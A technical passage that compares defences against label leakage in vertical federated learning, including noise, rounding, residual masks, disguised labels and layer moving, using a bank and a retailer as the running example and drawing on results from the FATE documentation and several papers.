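FATE offers two forms of logistic regression for vertically split data, and they differ on this point. In the "coordinated" form, which follows Hardy and others, a coordinator that FATE calls the arbiter holds the secret keys. *Federated Logistic Regression*, FATE's documentation for version 2.0, states that the arbiter computes the gradient and transfers it to each party. A retailer using this form therefore still receives the batch gradient that residual reconstruction needs. The arbiter can also obtain the complete model weights when several parties contribute features, so all of them have to trust it.

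The other form, SSHE-LR, has no arbiter and follows the CAESAR paper. The documentation calls the coordinated form less secure and recommends SSHE-LR wherever possible, but the corresponding page for version 1.11 doesn't include this warning. The documentation doesn't list which values SSHE-LR decrypts, and it notes that the code may differ from the paper. CAESAR hides the batch gradients, so SSHE-LR should too, but a company that depends on this would have to check the code.

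Users' settings also affect the risk. By default, FATE 1.11 puts the whole dataset into one batch. With 30,000 customers, an honest retailer would need 30,000 independent features to solve for the residuals, and one using the packing trick would need 968. Choosing small batches for faster training removes this protection. Version 1.11 also supports just one feature-only party in SSHE-LR, so a bank training with two retailers has to use the coordinated form.

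## How well do noise, compression and disguised labels protect, and at what cost?

The bank can alter the residuals that go into the batch gradient, which is much faster than hiding the gradient with a protocol that needs more computation. Tan and colleagues timed both approaches on two cloud machines. On their census data, training took more than 20 hours with the encrypted Baidu protocol and 100 seconds with altered, unencrypted residuals.

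If the bank defends its labels by replacing each residual rᵢ with an altered value r̃ᵢ, the retailer's summed gradient becomes Σᵢ r̃ᵢxᵢ, and the retailer can solve for the altered values as easily as for the real ones. The defence works only if the label is hard to infer from r̃ᵢ. But the model also has to learn from r̃ᵢ, so altering the residuals too much produces a poor model.

### Noise

The two customers have features (1, 2) and (3, 1) and residuals 0.7 and −0.4. The bank adds random noise of −0.9 to the first residual and 0.1 to the second, which gives −0.2 and −0.3. The retailer's summed gradient is now (−1.1, −0.7) instead of (−0.5, 1). The retailer solves the equations without error, gets −0.2 and −0.3, and concludes that both customers defaulted, although the first one repaid.

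The noise hurts training less than it hurts the attack, because its average is zero and each gradient combines many customers. In a batch of 256, averaging shrinks the typical size of the noise 16 times. Kang and colleagues compared four ways to add it to the cut-layer gradients:

- Laplace noise adds a random number to every entry, from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The bank chooses its scale.
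- Isotropic noise adds a Gaussian random number to every entry. Its standard deviation is αD/√m, where D is the length of the longest gradient in the batch, m is the number of entries and α is a strength between 2.75 and 25.
- Max-norm noise multiplies a customer's whole gradient by 1 + e, where e is a Gaussian random number with standard deviation √(D²/‖d‖² − 1).
- Marvell, which works only with two classes, gives each class its own noise. It chooses the two noise distributions so that the noisy gradients of both classes look as alike as possible, within a limit on the total amount of noise.

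In logistic regression the gradient is a single number, so the standard deviation of isotropic noise is at least 2.75 times the largest residual in the batch. Even for that residual, the noisy gradient has the correct sign at most 64% of the time.

Max-norm noise is weaker. It gives all gradients the same average squared length, which defeats an attacker who ranks customers by gradient length. But the longest gradient in the batch receives no noise, and a residual half the size of the largest keeps its sign 72% of the time. If training starts from zero weights, every residual in the first batch is 0.5 or −0.5. Because these are all the same size, the method adds no noise, and the retailer can read that batch's labels as if there were no defence.

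The retailer can also reduce the noise by averaging. If the system uses the exact sigmoid, a customer's residual keeps the same sign in every pass through the data, while independent noise changes each time. If the retailer recovers a customer's noisy residual in ten passes, averaging the ten values makes the noise about three times smaller. This helps less for customers whose residuals shrink as the model learns.

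### Noise against attacks on the batch gradient

Kang and colleagues tested residual reconstruction and gradient inversion attacks on vertical logistic regression, trying most defences at several strengths. For each defence, the table shows the strength that best balanced leakage and accuracy. Leakage is measured in AUC points above guessing, and accuracy loss is the drop in the joint model's AUC.

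| Defence | Credit: cost | Credit: residual reconstruction | Credit: gradient inversion | Vehicle: cost | Vehicle: residual reconstruction | Vehicle: gradient inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 0 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Isotropic noise | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Laplace noise | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Max-norm noise | 0.1 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 25.9 |
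| Dropping entries | 3.5 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 2.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Rounding | 0.6 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Isotropic and Laplace noise stop both attacks almost completely on the credit data and lower AUC by less than one point. Max-norm noise barely affects model performance, but gradient inversion retains 25.9 points on the vehicle data. Part of the reason is probably that the two classes there are equally common, so many residuals have similar sizes and receive little noise.

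The best scale for Laplace noise was 0.1 on the credit data and 0.01 on the vehicle data, so a bank that copied a setting from another project could easily get it wrong. In logistic regression, the bank can check the sign test without the retailer's help because it knows both the noisy residuals and the labels.

This check would miss some of the leakage. On the vehicle data with isotropic noise, the sign test scored only 3.1 points above guessing when the retailer saw each customer's noisy gradient. The attacks on the batch gradient scored 5.0 and 8.3 points above guessing, although the batch gradient contains no information that the individual gradients lack.

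A likely reason is that solving the equations removes some of the noise. If the batch is larger than the number of features, the usual least-squares solution keeps only the part of the noisy residuals that a weighted sum of the retailer's features can reproduce. That part still carries label information because the labels partly follow the features, while much of the noise is removed because it is unrelated to them. With 50 features and a batch of 500, only about a tenth of the noise's variance remains.

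A drop of 0.8 points in AUC may also be larger than it sounds. The bank joins the training to improve on the model it could train alone, so the drop should be compared with that improvement. Kang and colleagues don't give the AUC of a model the bank trained alone.

Marvell did best overall among the defences tested on neural networks against norm and direction scoring in two-class tasks. With features on both sides, it cut the result of direction scoring from 50 points to between 2.0 and 5.9 across four datasets, and lowered task performance by at most 1.4 points. The defences generally did worse when the bank held only labels. In that setting, on the Criteo advertising data, Marvell lowered task performance by 4.9 points, and direction scoring still achieved 13.3 points.

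### Dropping and rounding entries

Compression was originally a way to save bandwidth. It reduces the information in a gradient without adding randomness. One form keeps only the largest entries, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. Another, used in DiscreteSGD, rounds each entry to the nearest point on a coarse grid.

Rounding often leaves the label readable. Suppose two customers have the cut-layer gradients (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, −0.6), and the bank rounds them to multiples of 0.25, giving (0.25, −0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, −0.5). The retailer now recovers the rounded values from its equations, but the negative entries, which reveal the labels, are in the same positions.

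The grid in DiscreteSGD runs from two standard deviations below the average entry to two above it. The entries of a softmax gradient sum to zero, so their average is zero. With an even number of steps, zero is a grid point, so a negative entry can become zero but never positive.

Entries outside the grid become zero, but this does not hide the label in an untrained model with ten classes. The true class has an entry of −0.9 and the others have 0.1, so the standard deviation is 0.3 and the grid ends at −0.6. The −0.9 becomes zero, but the other nine entries stay positive, so the true class still has the lowest entry.

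In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,048, rounding gradients to 12 steps gave almost no protection. Gradient inversion still succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 89.3% without a defence, while the joint model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 71.1%.

In logistic regression, the average residual need not be zero, so the grid can shift and small residuals can change sign. This may be one reason why, in Kang and colleagues' experiments, rounding nearly stopped both attacks on the vehicle data but had almost no effect on the credit data. They don't explain the difference.

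Dropping entries did even worse in Liu, Zou and colleagues' test. Keeping a tenth of the entries reduced the joint model's accuracy to 18.2%, and gradient inversion still recovered 87.4% of the labels. Early in training, the largest entry in a customer's gradient belongs to the true class, so a rule that keeps the largest entries tends to keep the label. (The sign test, in a separate run in which the model learned nothing at all, fell to 0.6%.)

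### Masking the residuals in logistic regression

Tan and colleagues designed three masks specifically against residual reconstruction. Two of them satisfy local differential privacy, which limits how much one masked value can reveal. For any two possible residuals, the probability of producing a given masked value may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε means strong privacy. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

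The additive mask is Laplace noise with scale 2/ε, because two residuals can differ by at most 2. The bank sends the masked residuals unencrypted. Tan and colleagues conclude that the mask protects labels with only a slight drop in accuracy, and the drop is indeed small at ε = 10. They don't report how well an attack does against the mask, but this can be calculated from the formula for a single reading. The second column below gives the result for a residual of 0.5.

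| ε | Sign still correct | breast-cancer accuracy | sklearn-digits accuracy | census-income accuracy | give-me-some-credit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mask | 100% | 97.4% | 91.1% | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 96% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 82.1% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 61% | 92.1% | 89.2% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 87.7% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 77.4% |

At the setting where the model loses almost no accuracy, the retailer reads 96% of these labels correctly. Meaningful protection begins around ε = 1 and lowers the model's accuracy by two to five points. Even then, the guarantee covers only one training round. If the residual stayed near 0.5 for ten passes, averaging the readings would raise the share of labels read correctly from 61% to about 71%.

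The multiplicative mask raises very small residuals to a minimum size, multiplies every residual by Laplace noise, and then limits the size of the result. The experiments can't have used the formula as printed. Its noise is centred on zero, so the masked value would have a random sign, and a model would have almost nothing to learn from. Yet Tan and colleagues report 89.7% accuracy on the digits at ε = 10, close to the 91.1% without a mask. The noise in their experiments probably had a different centre.

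The hybrid mask avoids accuracy loss by hiding who is in the batch. The bank gives the retailer a list of customers that is longer than the real batch, with an encrypted residual for each customer in the batch and an encrypted zero for everyone else. The retailer can't tell the two apart, and the zeros don't change the gradient. If the list is longer than the retailer's number of features, the equations the retailer would solve to recover the residuals have infinitely many solutions. Training took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as with the Baidu protocol.

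The retailer can still try every subset of the list. The equations have a solution for the true subset and, as long as the real batch is smaller than the number of features, no solution for most wrong ones. Tan and colleagues estimate that this search takes L(L + 1) × 2^(L − 2) steps for a list of L customers, and argue that it is infeasible when L is large enough. For census-income, where L is 90, it takes about 10³⁰ steps. For give-me-some-credit, where L is 15, it takes about two million, which a laptop can do in less than a second. A bank would need a much longer list than the retailer's ten features alone require.

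### Noise under encryption

In *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, Hu and colleagues have each party add Gaussian noise to its part of the residuals before encrypting it. The encrypted number the retailer receives already contains the noise, so the packing trick, which gives a cheating retailer more equations, only helps it find the same noisy values.

The amount of noise is derived from differential privacy, but the usual guarantee is not claimed because both parties already know who is in the dataset. Protection is instead measured by recalculating how many steps the sign attack is sure to work for. With a learning rate of 0.1 and zero starting weights, noise that can shift the gradient by up to 1 in each step shortens this period from about 28 steps to about 12.

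This number is a poor measure of safety because it only gives a period in which the attack is sure to work. Even if that period is shorter, the attack may still work afterwards. The calculation is also incomplete, because it accounts for the effect of noise on the model's scores but not for the noise in the residual that the retailer reads.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST zeros and ones, the label attack did no better than guessing at any noise level they tried, including ε = 0.5. At that level the noise had a standard deviation above 10, while the values it covered started at 2 or −2. The joint model still reached more than 90% test accuracy at ε = 0.2, but zeros and ones are very easy to tell apart, and the same noise might ruin accuracy on a harder task. They report similar results on the credit data.

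### Training on disguised labels

Liu, Zou and colleagues instead use a confusional autoencoder, which lets the bank train on false labels that only it can translate back. Before joint training begins, the bank uses randomly generated labels to train two small networks: an encoder that turns a true label into a false one, and a decoder that reverses this. The networks are trained to make the decoder recover the true label, and to make the false label differ from the true one and spread its weight over several classes.

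For the three loan classes, a possible code would be:

| True label | False label (on time, late, defaulted) |
|---|---|
| repaid on time | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| repaid late | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| defaulted | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

If the model gives a customer who repaid late the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the bank now sends back (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) − (0.5, 0, 0.5) = (−0.3, 0.5, −0.2). The first entry is the lowest, so the retailer concludes that the customer repaid on time. After training, the bank uses the decoder to turn the model's predictions into real classes.

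The gradients contain no noise, so the model learns almost as well as before. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with a batch of 2,048 for gradient inversion and four labelled images per class for model completion. The model's accuracy differs between the table's two halves because they come from separate runs.

| Defence | Gradient inversion | Joint model | Passive model completion | Joint model |
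|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 81.5% | 69.8% | 81.1% |
| Laplace noise | 14.4% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 51.7% |
| Rounding | 89.0% | 71.1% | 25.2% | 67.1% |
| Disguised labels | 26.3% | 80.6% | 66.1% | 80.1% |
| Disguised labels and rounding | 6.0% | 74.3% | 31.7% | 79.3% |

Disguised labels lower accuracy by about one point and reduce gradient inversion's success rate from 89% to 26%. They hardly affect model completion, and the small code above shows why. Every customer who repaid late has the same false label. In the first training step, an untrained model gives everyone probabilities of about one third, so the gradients form three clean groups, one for each true class. The retailer can tell which group is which once it knows the label of one customer in each. Joint training also teaches the retailer's bottom model to separate the same three groups.

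The disguise is even weaker with only two classes. The decoder needs two different false labels, so the retailer always sees two groups. A retailer that knows defaults are rare can tell which group defaulted without any labelled customers. The sign test on disguised ten-class labels scored between 0.0% and 0.1%, well below the 10% from guessing, so the negative entry reliably pointed to a wrong class. If a test is always wrong with two classes, the retailer can reverse its answers to get the true labels.

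Adding rounding makes up for some of this. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that the combination cut passive model completion to 31.7% while reducing accuracy by less than two points. The active version of the attack, in which the retailer enlarges its own updates, still recovered 64.0%.

### Keeping the signs and randomising the sizes

Zhu and colleagues designed VFLDefender to counter their own attack, VFLRecon, which uses complete records to learn how gradients relate to labels and features. The bank replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient at the top model's output with a random number of the same sign, within fixed limits. It then runs the backward calculation as usual.

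| Dataset | Labels recovered, no defence | With VFLDefender | Baseline without joint training | Accuracy lost by the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive | 86.2% | 69.5% | 62.2% | 1.0 points |
| Criteo | 91.2% | 58.3% | 55.4% | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 0.5 points |

The attack keeps only a few points of its advantage over a model that ignores the joint training. On Sensorless Drive, the error in reconstructed features also rose from 0.01 to 0.14, against a baseline of 0.22. With Marvell, the attack recovered 77% to 82% of labels on the same data, but Marvell was designed for two classes and two of these datasets have ten or more. DP-SGD, a standard way to train with differential privacy, reduced recovery to around the baseline or below, but it lowered the joint model's accuracy by 34 to 38 points at ε = 10.

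Scores below the baseline don't indicate extra protection. With strong random noise on Sensorless Drive, label recovery fell to 14%, but an attacker could have reached 62% without using the gradients.

VFLDefender preserves the signs of the gradient entries and depends on the top model to hide them. A trained top model mixes the entries before they reach the retailer. If the top model is a fixed softmax, the retailer receives them directly, and the negative entry still marks the true class. The sign test would recover every label, so the defence is useless in logistic regression. Zhu and colleagues tested VFLDefender only against VFLRecon.

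### What the trained model gives away anyway

The retailer can also ignore the gradients and predict the labels from its own trained weights. Kang and colleagues measured how much label information this leaks in logistic regression under each defence, again in AUC points.

| Defence | Credit: cost | Credit: leakage | Vehicle: cost | Vehicle: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.8 | 0 | 41.7 |
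| Isotropic noise | 0.8 | 19.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Laplace noise | 1.0 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 39.2 |
| Max-norm noise | 0.1 | 21.7 | 0.3 | 40.5 |
| Dropping entries | 3.5 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Rounding | 0.5 | 19.9 | 0.9 | 41.0 |

Isotropic noise cuts gradient inversion on the credit data from 18.1 points to 1.0, but a retailer that waits until training ends and uses its weights still gets 19.6. The noise lowers this attack, which was already the retailer's best, by only 2.2 points.

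This is because the defences rely on noise that cancels out over many customers and training steps. The model therefore still learns the link between features and labels, and part of that link ends up in the retailer's weights.

The two exceptions on the vehicle data suggest that a defence can prevent this when the bank hardly needs the retailer's data. Isotropic noise reduced the leakage from the weights to 1.0 point, and the joint model lost only 0.8 points. The retailer's part of the model had apparently stopped predicting anything, leaving the bank's part to make the predictions alone. Both parties hold sensor recordings of the same vehicles, so each can largely replace the other.

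Neural networks show the same pattern. On ten-class CIFAR-10, with both parties holding features, Laplace noise cut model completion's gain from 31.0 points of accuracy to 1.2, but it also cut the joint model's accuracy by 4.6 points. When the bank had only labels, no defence stopped model completion while keeping the joint model's loss of accuracy acceptable. Isotropic noise came closest, cutting the gain from 42.8 points to 14.3, but the joint model lost 25.1 points. Kang and colleagues advise against using label-only split networks in production.

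A gradient defence can still protect individual customers' labels. Suppose 1,000 customers have identical purchases and 50 of them defaulted. The retailer's trained weights give all 1,000 the same score and reveal a 5% default risk. Unprotected residuals also reveal which 50 defaulted. With enough noise, the retailer still learns the group's risk but can't reliably identify the customers who defaulted.

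Noise helps most when the batch is small enough for the equations to have one solution. Without noise, the retailer would learn every label, a leakage of 50 points, and noise can reduce that to roughly what the weights reveal. In a large batch, the batch gradient may already reveal less than the weights, so noise adds little protection. To reduce leakage below what the weights reveal, the bank has to prevent the retailer from holding its own weights, as secret-shared training does, or reduce how much the retailer's part of the model learns.

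### Moving layers to the bank's side

In 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues proposed a defence that reduces what the retailer's part of the model learns by moving some of its layers to the bank, keeping the total number of layers the same. They tested it against clustering and model completion attacks on split networks in which the active party held only labels.

| Dataset | Clustering, original cut | Clustering, three layers moved | Model completion, original cut | Model completion, three layers moved |
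|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The joint model's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points, mostly for the better. Liu, Xu and colleagues say that moving three layers reduces the attacks' accuracy to that of random guessing, which is nearly true of clustering on CINIC-10, where guessing scores 10%. But model completion lost half of its accuracy on CINIC-10 and much less elsewhere, and on SVHN it still found almost two thirds of the labels. An attacker with a few labelled customers therefore keeps most of its advantage on several datasets.

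Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the defence as having no overhead because the total number of layers doesn't change, but the bank has to run more of them. The retailer also processes its data less before sending it, which may make its features easier to reconstruct. The defence can't help in logistic regression, where the retailer's part is a single layer, because moving that layer to the bank would mean handing over the customers' purchase records.
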